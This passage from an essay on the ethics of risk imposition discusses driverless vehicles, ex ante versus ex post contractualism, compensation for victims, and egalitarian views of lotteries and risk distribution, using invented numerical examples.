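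Some evidence suggests that improvements can reach people who don't drive. In 28 countries with data by age, the road death rate for children under 15 fell by 36.7 per cent between 2014 and 2024, compared with 16.3 per cent for all ages, according to the International Transport Forum. Better crossings and child seats would be welcome explanations. But the rate would also fall if parents kept their children indoors because the streets were dangerous, in which case the children would be safer but less free to go out.

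### Cars without drivers

An empty self-driving van imposes a risk on everyone around it and has nobody inside to bear any in return, so it seems to be a clear case of nonreciprocal risk, like a plane flying over houses. Removing the driver makes the risk only slightly less reciprocal for pedestrians, because they already imposed almost no risk on him. In the collisions in the table, 4,419 pedestrians and 12 people in cars died. Removing the driver makes a much bigger difference for people in other cars, who used to face drivers about as vulnerable as themselves.

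An empty van could also be safer for everyone outside it. Its makers could build it lighter because it has no passenger to protect. If its brakes failed, the software could steer it into a wall, which would be hard to demand of a human driver. If all this halved the danger to Maja, she would have good reason to prefer the empty van, even though the risk a driver imposes is slightly more reciprocal. She cares about how likely she is to die and what she gets in return, and the danger to the driver improves neither.

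It does give the driver a reason to be careful, at least around other vehicles. The company that operates an empty van needs some other reason, such as liability for every injury it causes.

Supporters of driverless vehicles often cite the statistic that human error and behaviour cause over 90 per cent of road accidents. *When human beings are like drunk robots* starts from their claim that the vehicles will save lives, and argues that it is wrong to put them on the road until they are safer than human drivers. Once they are safer for third parties, it argues, people who still drive themselves impose an unnecessary risk, as a drunk robot would. This argument has the same form as Maja's argument about slower traffic, with driverless vehicles as the alternative, but it is more demanding because drivers would have to give up driving altogether. Steel's suggestion that drivers should pay for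 the accidents they cause would let them continue. If only rich people could afford driverless cars, a ban on human driving would take the use of the roads away from people who already face more than their share of the danger.

Software makes mistakes of its own, some of which will appear only on real roads, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't show that driverless cars would prevent 90 per cent of accidents. Before car makers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them in laboratories with dummies of many sizes, including dummies representing infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers improved them by studying real accidents. Most of the people injured were ones the airbags were also protecting. But when a company tests a driverless car on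 a public street, some of the people its early mistakes put at risk will never ride in one.

A fall in total deaths also doesn't show who has become safer. Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year, 60 of them in cars and 40 outside. After a switch to driverless cars, 10 people a year die in cars and 45 outside. Judged by expected harm, the switch is much better, because total deaths have fallen to 55. But pedestrians and cyclists are in more danger than before. To apply Hansson's condition, we would need separate figures for people inside and outside the cars, and we would need to know what those outside had received in return.

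Software also makes the division of risk more deliberate. A human driver chooses by habit how much room to give a cyclist when overtaking, but a programmer chooses the distance in advance for millions of journeys. Suppose a car with one passenger is overtaking Maja on a road with oncoming lorries. The car hardly endangers the lorry drivers. Driving closer to Maja increases the risk to her, while driving closer to the lorries increases the risk to the passenger. The numbers are invented and represent deaths per billion overtakings.

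| Position of the car | Passenger's risk | Maja's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Maja | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Middle of the lane | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Close to the lorries | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A rule that puts the passenger first selects the position close to Maja. The manufacturer may like this rule, since the passenger is its customer, but it lets one person become safer by endangering another, much as Karin did with her heavier car. Minimizing total risk selects the middle of the lane. Equalizing the risks selects the position close to the lorries, which adds one expected death per billion overtakings. That is a small increase in return for a more equal division, though the passenger may wonder why his risk should double from 2 to 4, compared with the middle of the lane, when Maja's falls only from 5 to 4.

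Maja can answer that the journey is for the passenger's benefit. Slavny's Benefit Principle is about compensation, but a programmer could extend it to the risk itself, so that the passenger would bear more of the risk. Fault might matter too. It would seem less unfair for Maja to bear the larger risk if she were riding drunk and without lights, and fairer for the passenger to bear it if he had chosen a setting that made the car drive faster. But a car is unlikely to have reliable information about anyone's fault in the second before a crash, so a rule that depends on fault could easily endanger the wrong person.

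If the car is empty, most of this disagreement disappears because there is no passenger to protect. The position close to the lorries then has both the lowest total risk and the lowest risk to Maja.

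## What it means for a practice to benefit each exposed person

Whether a practice benefits someone depends on the baseline, the alternative we compare it with. Maja would prefer a driverless van to one with a driver because the driverless van is less likely to kill her, but she might not prefer it to a street with no vans. The answer also depends on whether we compare her prospects beforehand or how things turn out for her.

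### Three baselines

Suppose the town can arrange its traffic in four ways. Karin drives and Maja cycles. The invented numbers show how much better off each of them would be under each arrangement than with no motor traffic, after accounting for the risks.

| | Karin | Maja |
|---|---|---|
| No motor traffic | 0 | 0 |
| Fast traffic | 12 | 2 |
| Slow traffic and cycle paths | 11 | 4 |
| Slow traffic, cycle paths, and free buses paid for by drivers | 8 | 7 |

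The town currently has fast traffic. If the baseline is no practice at all, fast traffic benefits Maja, because it leaves her 2 better off. If the baseline is the best feasible alternative, fast traffic does not benefit her, because slower traffic would have given her at least 4. The baseline could also be her fair share under just institutions. Someone who thinks justice requires drivers to pay for buses would put that share at 7, and someone who thinks it requires only safe streets would put it at 4. Fast traffic gives her less than either share, while slow traffic without the buses falls short only if her share is 7.

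Nozick's definition of full compensation, which Endörfer (2025) quotes in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses a no-practice baseline. A payment fully compensates someone for an act if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the act. This baseline is a sensible minimum, but a practice can easily meet it when life without the practice would be bad. It can also be hard to say what life without the practice would be like. A town that had never had cars might have built a tramway and kept its shops within walking distance, and Maja might have been better off there than she is with fast traffic.

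The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer discusses, holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available with less risk. That counts against fast traffic, since slowing it down leaves Karin only 1 worse off. But Karin does best with fast traffic and Maja with free buses, so if each could insist on her own favourite, every arrangement would be rejected. The town could instead look at how far each arrangement leaves each resident below the best she could have had. Fast traffic leaves Maja 5 short, and free buses leave Karin 4 short. With slow traffic and no buses, the largest shortfall is Maja's 3, so nobody has as strong a complaint as Maja has under fast traffic or Karin has under free buses.

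The fair-share baseline is most useful when an injustice has made someone's alternatives bad. If Maja lives on a main road because landlords elsewhere refuse to rent to her, the other baselines may include her living there despite that injustice. However, the fair-share baseline is open to the same disagreements about distributive justice as Hansson's word "equitable".

### Prospects and outcomes

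Suppose a disease will kill one in every 100 people in a city of a million. A vaccine would prevent it but would kill one person in 10,000, and nobody can predict whom. The vaccine benefits everyone ex ante, that is, judged by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, because it raises each person's chance of survival from 99 to 99.99 per cent. But it harms some people ex post, judged by how things turn out, because about 99 of the roughly 100 people it kills would have survived the disease.

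Hansson's phrase "to her advantage" fits either reading, though the ex ante reading seems more natural because his condition is about exposure to risk. Philosophers have mostly debated which reading to use within contractualism, the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one by one instead of adding them together. For example, it would be wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has an objection nearly as strong as his. But if Bob faces only a small chance of death, contractualists have to decide whether his objection is to dying or to the small chance of dying.

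Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante reading. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, criticizes it and sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines:

- The *paralysing vaccine* saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- The *unreliable vaccine* gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of no protection.
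- The *selective vaccine* saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom the doctors can already identify.

Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. If the doctors cared only about one child, Ann, they would choose the unreliable vaccine, which has an expected value for her of 9.99, over the paralysing one, which has a value of 8. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors can tell each child, including those who will die, that they chose what was best for her given what they knew. They could not say this to the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine would leave to die. Frick therefore ranks the unreliable vaccine first, the paralysing vaccine second and the selective vaccine last.

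On the ex post reading, the doctors should choose the paralysing vaccine. With either of the other two, about 1,000 children will die, and each death is a greater burden than a paralysed leg. Frick thinks this reading misses an important difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing of a particular person that he will die.

Whether a vaccine benefits each child also depends on the baseline. None of the three vaccines leaves any child worse off than having no vaccine, even ex post, because the virus would have killed them all. The children who die after receiving the unreliable vaccine have a complaint only because the doctors could have given them the paralysing one.

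Aaron James, who also defends the ex ante reading, uses the example of ambulances. Letting them break traffic rules slightly raises everyone's risk of being hit by one, but each person also has a good chance of needing to get to hospital quickly. James can therefore justify the exemption by its advantage to each person, without counting how many lives it saves.

He and others also argue that the ex post reading prohibits too much. Suppose parts occasionally fall off planes and kill people below. Death is a greater burden than giving up flying, so on this reading air travel is impermissible if someone will foreseeably die. The same reasoning may also prohibit making toast. If twenty million households each made toast once a day, they would make it about seven billion times a year, and at Smith's odds of one in billions, the practice would probably kill a neighbour eventually.

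Endörfer, who defends the ex post reading, replies that on this reading a harm counts in full only if it is foreseeable. He suggests that a harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*, which he equates with near certainty that at least one person will suffer it. These conditions are not quite the same, because independent risks of 1/*n* leave only about a 63 per cent chance that anyone is harmed, as in McCarthy's river case. But Endörfer's main example, in which ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit, meets both conditions. On average there will be ten victims, and if the risks are independent, the chance that there will be none is about one in 22,000.

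### When someone is sure to suffer

Sophia Reibetanz defended the ex post reading by arguing that if we know a principle will leave someone seriously injured, we should give that person's complaint its full weight. Otherwise the complaint becomes weaker merely because we can't yet say who the victim will be.

Rüger makes a similar point with a hostage case. A villain has put twenty-six people in glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of weak glass and the other twenty-five are made of strong glass. You have to choose whether he fires one shot at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or one at each of the strong boxes. The strong glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will disfigure the people inside and lower each one's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. A contractualist will save Zeta, because none of the others stands to lose nearly as much as she does.

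Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being there. If the villain fires at the weak box, each hostage's expected wellbeing is about 9.62. If he fires at the others, it is about 9.52. So the ex ante reading implies that you should let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger objects that making the boxes opaque shouldn't change what you ought to do.

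Rüger also argues that the ex ante reading brings back the adding up of losses across people that contractualists reject. When everyone has the same chance of ending up in each position, a person's expected wellbeing is the group's total divided by the number of people. Killing one hostage reduces total wellbeing by 10, while disfiguring twenty-five reduces it by 12.5, so the ex ante reading gives the same answer as adding up the losses. He concludes that contractualists should amend the ex post reading rather than adopt Frick's view.

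The hostage case doesn't seem decisive. If all twenty-six understood the odds and begged you to choose the single shot, you would have to refuse for the sake of the person in the weak box, even though she is begging too. But she is begging only because she doesn't know she is in the weak box, and Reibetanz's argument gives some reason not to take advantage of her ignorance.

### Victims chosen by lottery

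Suppose that, instead of vaccinating the city, doctors can find a cure by performing fatal experiments on 100 residents chosen by lot. The cure will save everyone else. Each resident's chance of survival rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent, as with the vaccine. Most people would find the experiments horrifying, even though they would be as permissible as the vaccination if only prospects mattered.

Frick answers with what he calls a decomposition test. A procedure passes only if each separate choice people make in it is justifiable given everyone's prospects at that point. The experiment fails because, once Olof's name has come up, the next step means certain death for him, while stopping would expose any other resident to only a 1 per cent risk of death. As Zameska (2025) notes in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, what matters on a view that uses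 this test is how risks are distributed at the moment of choice, whatever the earlier distribution was. The vaccination passes because the doctors never have to inject someone they know the vaccine will kill.

Doctors could get around the test by having a machine draw the names and perform the experiments in a sealed building. Their only choice would be to turn it on, and at that moment everyone would have the same good prospects. Yet the experiments would hardly be more acceptable. A contractualist can avoid this result by allowing objections to a kind of conduct itself, apart from its effects on people's prospects. Endörfer takes this idea from Rahul Kumar, who gives discrimination and threats to autonomy as examples. Residents could object to being used as experimental material without their consent, and this objection wouldn't apply to a vaccine given to protect them. The objection, rather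 than the odds, would then explain the difference between the two cases.

### Identified and statistical victims

Rüger changes the vaccine case so that the doctors have tested every child and found 1,000 whom the selective vaccine won't help, but a computer failure has erased their names. For all the doctors know, each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of being saved. On Frick's view, they may now use the selective vaccine, though they could not while they had the names. If someone recovers the records before the injections begin, using the vaccine becomes impermissible again, even though nothing about the vaccine or the children has changed.

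Frick can't reply that the children in Rüger's case were doomed from the start while the victims of the unreliable vaccine were merely unlucky because, as Rüger points out, Frick assumes that the probabilities express what people know and doesn't think it matters morally whether an outcome is physically undetermined. Frick considers a case in which a very expensive test could identify the doomed children, and argues that vaccination is permissible because there are reasonable limits to what we must spend to find out. This suggests that planners must run cheap tests, so they can't make a policy permissible by deliberately staying ignorant. But it doesn't help Frick with the case of the lost records.

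Public health agencies often have to choose between people at high risk and a larger number at low risk. Suppose a health service can treat ten patients who each face a 90 per cent risk of death, or protect a million people who each face a risk of one in 10,000. Treating the ten would save nine lives on average, while protecting the million would save 100. On the ex ante reading, each patient has a far stronger claim than anyone in the larger group, so the service should treat the ten. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism can match our intuitions in many cases like this, but perhaps not all. The verdict that the service should save nine people rather than 100 may be one of the harder ones to accept.

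Rejecting the ex ante reading may not remove the priority for identified people. Zameska imagines a choice between pulling the trigger of a six-chambered revolver, loaded with one bullet and aimed at a person you can see, and destroying an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Each act has a one-in-six chance of killing one person. Zameska argues that even on the ex post reading you should destroy the box, because contractualism requires you to justify your act to actual people. You know that the person in front of the gun exists, but there may be nobody in the box to whom you owe a justification.

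This argument will probably persuade only people who already think that morality is based on being able to justify oneself to others. If someone is in the box, she is as real as the person in front of the gun, and it isn't her fault that you don't know she is there. But Zameska claims only that destroying the box avoids the risk of shooting at someone for the sake of nobody, not that it makes a death less likely.

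### People who dislike risk more than others

Even if the ex ante reading is correct, people can disagree about whether the same prospect is good for them. Suppose a practice gives each resident a guaranteed benefit of 3 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000. The expected loss is 2, so Olof, who goes by expected value, considers himself 1 better off. Maja is more cautious and counts the possible loss at twice its expected value, so she considers herself 1 worse off.

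If the town uses each person's own attitude to risk, the most timid resident can veto almost anything, and anyone who wants a veto has a reason to pretend to be timid. If it uses an average attitude instead, Maja must take a gamble she has rejected. Contractualists usually avoid both problems by considering the reasons that people in a given position normally have, rather than each actual person's wishes. Endörfer, for example, assumes that people's risk aversion is within a normal range. Maja would then have a complaint if her caution is fairly common, but not if she is unusually anxious. The town could also give cautious people something extra, though this may seem unfair to Olof, who would get less than Maja for bearing the same risk.

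These differences matter most when a practice benefits people only slightly. A child's parents would prefer the paralysing vaccine to the unreliable one only if they counted the chance of death at more than 200 times its expected value. The ex post reading mostly avoids the problem, because it gives foreseeable harms their full weight regardless of how likely each person is to suffer them.

### Risks that no single act creates

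So far, one agency has made each choice. But suppose 100,000 people drive through Maja's town, and the exhaust from each car raises her yearly risk of serious lung disease by one in 100 million. Together they raise it by one in 1,000. If we examine each car separately, including Karin's, we find a negligible risk and a substantial benefit, and we miss that Maja is bearing a serious risk for other people's convenience.

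James discussed risks of this kind in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017). A review in the online legal journal Jotwell links the article with Holmes's remark about railways and factories. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a response to James, describes systemic risks as the product of many people's connected actions, none of them wrongful and each a negligible cause of the risk. These risks can be hard to predict because the actions' effects don't always add up. For example, one bank can sell its bonds without much effect on the price, but if every bank sells on the same day, the price may collapse and ruin banks that had been careful.

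Because people have good reasons to take part in such activities, they share a responsibility to regulate the risks and distribute them fairly. For James, fairness requires reasonably available precautions that give each person at risk a favourable ratio of expected benefits to expected costs. He therefore assesses the practice ex ante and person by person, as Hansson does on the natural reading of his condition. The requirement to take available precautions is also stricter than a comparison with having no practice at all. As with the chemical plants, it would require cheap filters on the cars even if Maja already gained from traffic overall.

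Each driver's own duty is less clear. If Karin alone fits a filter, Maja's risk hardly changes. Karin's main duty is probably to support rules that require filters and to obey them once they exist.

### Compensation as part of the test

Endörfer argues that we should not separate the question of whether a practice is permissible from the question of what its victims are owed. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris falling from a plane. Society could have banned air travel, permitted it without compensating victims, or permitted it and compensated them. On either reading, Jeb can object to the second option if paying him would burden others little. On the ex ante reading, this is because the promise of payment improves his prospects. On the ex post reading, it is because the payment makes his injury less of a burden. If the payment is large enough, his complaint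 is no longer stronger than that of passengers who would lose air travel, so flying can be permissible even on the ex post reading.

But the two readings lead to different kinds of payment. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. An airline could pay that sum to each victim, or pay everyone under the flight paths $0.50 beforehand and nothing more. With ten million people at risk and ten expected victims, both schemes cost $5 million. Someone who goes by expected value has no reason beforehand to prefer either scheme, and would rather have $1 now than the promise of $500,000 if he is hit. If Jeb took the dollar and then lost his arm, it would be callous to tell him that he had already been compensated. Endörfer considers this a serious objection to the ex ante reading.

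One reply is that everyone has a duty to help people in Jeb's position, whatever the airline has paid. Endörfer objects to this reply whether the duty requires little help or a lot. If it covers only emergency care, leaving Jeb without a prosthesis or his lost income is still callous. If it requires as much help as $500,000 would provide, the ex post reading could permit air travel too, and the ex ante reading would lose its main advantage.

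Another reply is that ordinary people are risk-averse and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer says that they would still accept a large enough sum in advance, such as $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 per passenger if a hundred million passengers split it. Passengers could reasonably object, since insuring the victims would cost them only five cents each. But most people would probably give up a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 for much less than $10,000. If they accepted $5, each passenger would pay only 50 cents, so Endörfer's objection still seems to hold. A defender of the ex ante reading could use prospects to decide whether to permit flying and judge separately what victims should receive, but would then no longer be judging everything by prospects.

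Compensation can't solve the problem if the debris kills Jeb. Endörfer thinks the ex post reading can sometimes permit a practice that kills people if more would die without it. For example, if speeding ambulances will kill one person but two patients will die if the ambulances obey the speed limit, the complaints on both sides are equally strong, and the second patient's life can break the tie. Passengers who miss a flight have no comparable complaint. Endörfer accepts that we should perhaps stop routing planes over homes and setting speed limits that will almost certainly lead to deaths. On this view, the lives saved might justify a town's ambulances, but Karin's trips to the cinema would be much harder to defend.

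## Equal chances and the fair distribution of risk

A practice can improve everyone's prospects and still leave some people in much more danger than others. Suppose Karin and Maja each have a yearly risk of 4 in 100,000 of dying in traffic, and a new road would reduce Karin's risk to 1 in 100,000 and Maja's to 3 in 100,000. Both would be safer, but Maja's risk would be three times Karin's. Ex ante egalitarians hold that such inequality between people's prospects matters in itself, so equal chances can make a distribution fairer. They can still favor building the road, because both women gain from it.

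### Diamond's coin toss

The best-known case for this view comes from the economist Peter Diamond's two-page comment *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a reply to John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had derived a form of utilitarianism from three assumptions, which Piller lists in *Treating Broome Fairly*: individuals maximise their own expected utility, social welfare rises when individuals' expected utilities rise, and society's choices also obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Together these imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, which excludes a preference for equality.

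Suppose there is one indivisible prize, and Ann and Bob would benefit from it equally. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) assigns the prize a value of 4 and compares giving it to Ann with tossing a coin for it.

| | Give it to Ann: heads | Give it to Ann: tails | Toss for it: heads | Toss for it: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The axiom at stake is independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some state of the world, that state should make no difference to the choice between them. Here, both options give Ann the prize if the coin lands heads, so only tails can matter. If it lands tails, one option gives the prize to Ann and the other to Bob, and an impartial planner doesn't mind who gets it. The planner should therefore be indifferent between giving Ann the prize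 and tossing the coin.

Diamond thinks this answer is wrong, because only the toss gives Bob a chance. He accepts the axioms for individuals but rejects them for society. An ex ante egalitarian can express the same preference by summing the square roots of each person's expected utility, since the square root gives more weight to gains for people who have less. Giving Ann the prize scores √4 + √0 = 2. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 2, so it scores √2 + √2, or about 2.83. An ex post egalitarian who applies the square root to outcomes is indifferent, because both options score 2 however the coin lands.

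Philosophers and economists disagree about whether to give up the sure-thing principle. Adler and Sanchirico, in *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), use Diamond's example to test the principle and favour judging policies by their outcomes. More recently, Richard Bradley has considered whether someone evaluating policies impartially may have attitudes to risk that violate it. If such attitudes are permissible, a planner who prefers the coin toss is not irrational merely because she violates the principle.

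### Why a lottery can be fair

Diamond's example appeals to an intuition about fairness but doesn't explain it. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that utilitarianism can't adequately explain it either. His own explanation starts from claims. A claim is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. Pupils, for example, have a claim to proper teaching. Piller stresses that we should both satisfy people's claims and treat equal claims equally, and that only the second requirement concerns fairness.

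If Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible prize, a lottery treats them equally in giving them the same chance, but unequally in that only one of them will get the prize. A lottery is therefore fairer than choosing Ann outright, though less fair than giving the prize to nobody. We should usually hold the lottery anyway, because giving the prize to nobody would waste it.

Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one is to toss a coin. He adds that we should save the five without tossing it, because saving four more lives matters more than fairness.

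A simpler explanation of why lotteries seem fair is that they prevent favouritism. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) call this the "prophylactic view", a name they take from David Wasserman. They call the idea that a chance is itself something to share out the "distributive view". The two views differ about a planner whom everyone knows to be impartial. She may as well hand the prize to Ann on the prophylactic view, but on the distributive view she should still toss the coin, because otherwise Bob gets no share of anything.

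The same disagreement arises over dangers. Suppose one of two equally able workers must risk death to close a valve in a leaking factory. Each has an equal claim not to be killed, so on the distributive view they should draw lots. On the prophylactic view, an impartial manager could send whichever worker was standing nearer. Many people would accept that in an emergency, but if the valve leaked every week and the same worker always stood nearer, he would have a strong complaint even against a manager with no favourites. This supports the distributive view, at least for repeated risks.

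### One expected death among a hundred people

Risk analysts often use "risk" to mean the expected number of deaths, a usage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 report. By that measure, the three options in the table below are equally risky.

- Under option A, one named person dies.
- Under option B, each of a hundred people runs an independent 1 per cent risk of death.
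- Under option C, there is a 1 per cent chance that all hundred die together, and otherwise nobody dies.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each person's risk | 100% for one, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one death | 100% | about 63% | 1% |
| Average number of unequal pairs | 99 | about 98 | 0 |

The last row measures inequality of outcomes by counting the pairs in which one person lives and the other dies. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs. Under A, the person who dies forms an unequal pair with each of the 99 survivors. Under B, the chance that exactly one member of a given pair dies is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98 per cent, so the expected number of unequal pairs is about 98. Under C, everyone lives or everyone dies, so there are no unequal pairs.

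Spreading the risk evenly, as B does, therefore equalizes people's prospects but leaves outcomes almost as unequal on average as they are under A. An ex ante egalitarian prefers B to A but has no equality-based reason to prefer B to C, since both give everyone a 1 per cent risk. An ex post egalitarian has a reason to prefer C to B, because only C is equal in every outcome.

Many people will still think C is the worst of the three. They may care about the children who would never be born, the work that nobody would finish, or the town that would disappear. These are serious reasons, but they concern the size of the loss rather than its distribution among the hundred. Equality of risk is not by itself a reason to object to a shared catastrophe, so it is of limited use against any technology that exposes everyone at once, including frontier AI. A fairness-based theory could still object to C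 because some of those exposed gain nothing from it, or because nobody asked them.

### Spreading risk or avoiding disasters

People who want to spread risk evenly often also want to avoid large disasters. In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that these two preferences conflict, even when only two people are at risk.

Suppose a factory has to discharge a chemical near the homes of Karin and Olof. The factory can send all of the chemical past Olof's home, which gives him a 2*p* risk of death, where *p* is a small number, and gives Karin none. Or it can divide the discharge, which gives each of them an independent risk of *p*. The chance that both die is then *p* × *p*.

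| Number of deaths | All of it past Olof | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 2*p* | 1 − 2*p* + *p*² |
| 1 | 2*p* | 2*p* − 2*p*² |
| 2 | 0 | *p*² |

Expected deaths are 2*p* either way. Dividing the discharge lowers the chance of exactly one death by 2*p*², and raises the chance of no deaths and the chance of two deaths by *p*² each. If *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(2) are the values a planner gives to no deaths, one death and two deaths, she prefers to divide the discharge only if *u*(0) + *u*(2) is greater than 2*u*(1). This means she would have to prefer an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death, an attitude decision theorists call risk prone.

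Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters prefers the opposite, because she thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one. Suppose she counts one death as a harm of 1 and two deaths as a harm of 3, and *p* is 1 per cent. The expected harm is 0.02 if Olof bears the whole risk and 0.0201 if he shares it with Karin (0.0198 from the chance of exactly one death plus 0.0003 from the chance of two). She should therefore send the whole discharge past Olof.

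The derivation assumes that the planner cares only about the number of deaths. Suppose the factory could draw lots for each discharge and send all of it past the house drawn. Karin and Olof would each have a risk of *p*, and they could never both die. This seems to satisfy both preferences. But the probabilities of no deaths, one death and two deaths are the same as when the factory always chooses Olof, so a planner who considers only the number of deaths has no reason to prefer drawing lots. The case has the same structure as Diamond's example, with a danger in place of the prize. The conflict in *Equity and Public Risk* is real when the risks are independent, but it doesn't show that everyone who cares about equal risk must welcome gambles with more lives.

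Later work allowed for such distinctions. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) examined six equity axioms for a society of two people and identified which are compatible. He considered how a given number of expected deaths is distributed over four outcomes: both people live, only the first dies, only the second dies, or both die. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) separated the fairness of the process that leads to deaths from the fairness of who dies.

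Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) tested people's preferences between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* and independent risks of 1/*N* for everyone. The results suggested that most people wanted to avoid catastrophe rather than to promote equity in Keeney's sense. With a hundred people, preferring the certain death means giving up about a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies to avoid about a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. But respondents could have cared a great deal about equal risk and still given this answer, because each person's own risk is 1/*N* in both cases.

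A newer finding is also hard to interpret as support for equal chances. Healthcare Economist's *Inequality aversion and option value* (2025) reports that researchers found more support for equality when people valued uncertain future outcomes than when they weighed definite ones. The researchers had suggested that this might happen if caution about their own prospects affects people more than dislike of inequality between people. Someone who supports equality for that reason may mainly want insurance.

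### After the coin has landed

Suppose the planner tosses the coin and it lands heads, so Ann should get the prize. The planner can now give it to her, which leaves Bob no chance, or toss again, which gives him an even chance. This is the same choice the planner faced before the first toss. A planner who preferred to toss then should apparently prefer to toss now, and again after each later toss, so Ann would never get the prize. Fleurbaey traces this objection, known as dynamic inconsistency, to several economists and to Broome.

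The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that the planner may take the past into account and should compare people's prospects only at the relevant time. In their view, once Bob has had his chance, he has no claim to another. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give a reason for this. After the toss, Bob's chance no longer adds to his wellbeing, but he still had a fair chance.

Broome goes further and counts fairness as part of the outcome, so "Ann wins after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the prize without a toss" are different outcomes, and the first may be better. The planner can then prefer the toss without violating the sure-thing principle, because the two options no longer have the same result when the coin lands heads. But if we can redescribe outcomes whenever someone violates the principle, it no longer rules anything out. Redescription seems acceptable here because people care about having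 had a fair chance for reasons unrelated to preserving the principle. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, study how to include this kind of fairness when evaluating outcomes.

Epstein and Segal's reply depends heavily on when people's chances must be equal. A company might tell people who live beside its plant that before birth they had the same chance as anyone else of being born there. A defender of the reply can answer that a past chance counts only if somebody offered it as a way to distribute this burden.

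That answer still leaves the problem of the fatal medical experiments on people chosen by lot. Frick's decomposition test rules them out because it excludes the earlier draw. In Epstein and Segal's reply, the earlier draw counts, so an ex ante egalitarian who accepts that reply can't also rely on Frick's test. She needs a different objection to the experiments, such as the victims' lack of consent.

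### Making everyone equally unsafe

Suppose Maja has a 3 per cent risk of dying because her house stands over an old mine, and nobody can reduce it. Olof's risk is 1 per cent. The mayor could equalise their risks by storing enough explosives next to Olof to raise his to 3 per cent. This would be dreadful and would not help Maja. If equality of risk matters in itself, though, the plan seems better in one respect. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

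Broome's theory is open to the objection because giving a good to nobody is perfectly fair to people with equal claims to it. He can reply that fairness is only one consideration, and that Olof's safety easily outweighs it here. Piller adds examples in which levelling down seems less strange. Two children who can't agree on a Sunday outing may each prefer staying at home to a lottery that the other might win, and two competing firms may each prefer that the state give a subsidy to neither. But the children and the firms want to avoid falling behind a rival. Maja gains nothing from Olof's being in danger, so it is harder to see how that would be good in even one respect.

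An egalitarian can at least avoid recommending the mayor's plan. The plan always scores worse under the square-root formula, because lowering Olof's expected utility without raising anyone else's lowers the total. Hansson's condition also rules it out, because the explosives would expose Olof to a risk that brings him no advantage. Equal risk seems most defensible as a way to choose among arrangements that already benefit each exposed person.

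### Deciding as one would with full information

Another objection is that people's prospects can look fine even when the result is sure to be bad. Fleurbaey imagines a change in climate that will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse, and the two are equally likely. Suppose both regions now have a wellbeing of 5, and after the change one will have 9 and the other 1. Each region's expected wellbeing is still 5, so an ex ante egalitarian considers the change harmless. Yet she would regard either possible result as worse than the present.

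Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve develop this into an argument against *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any alternative would. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8 each). The second gives one child perfect sight (1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one who gets perfect sight.

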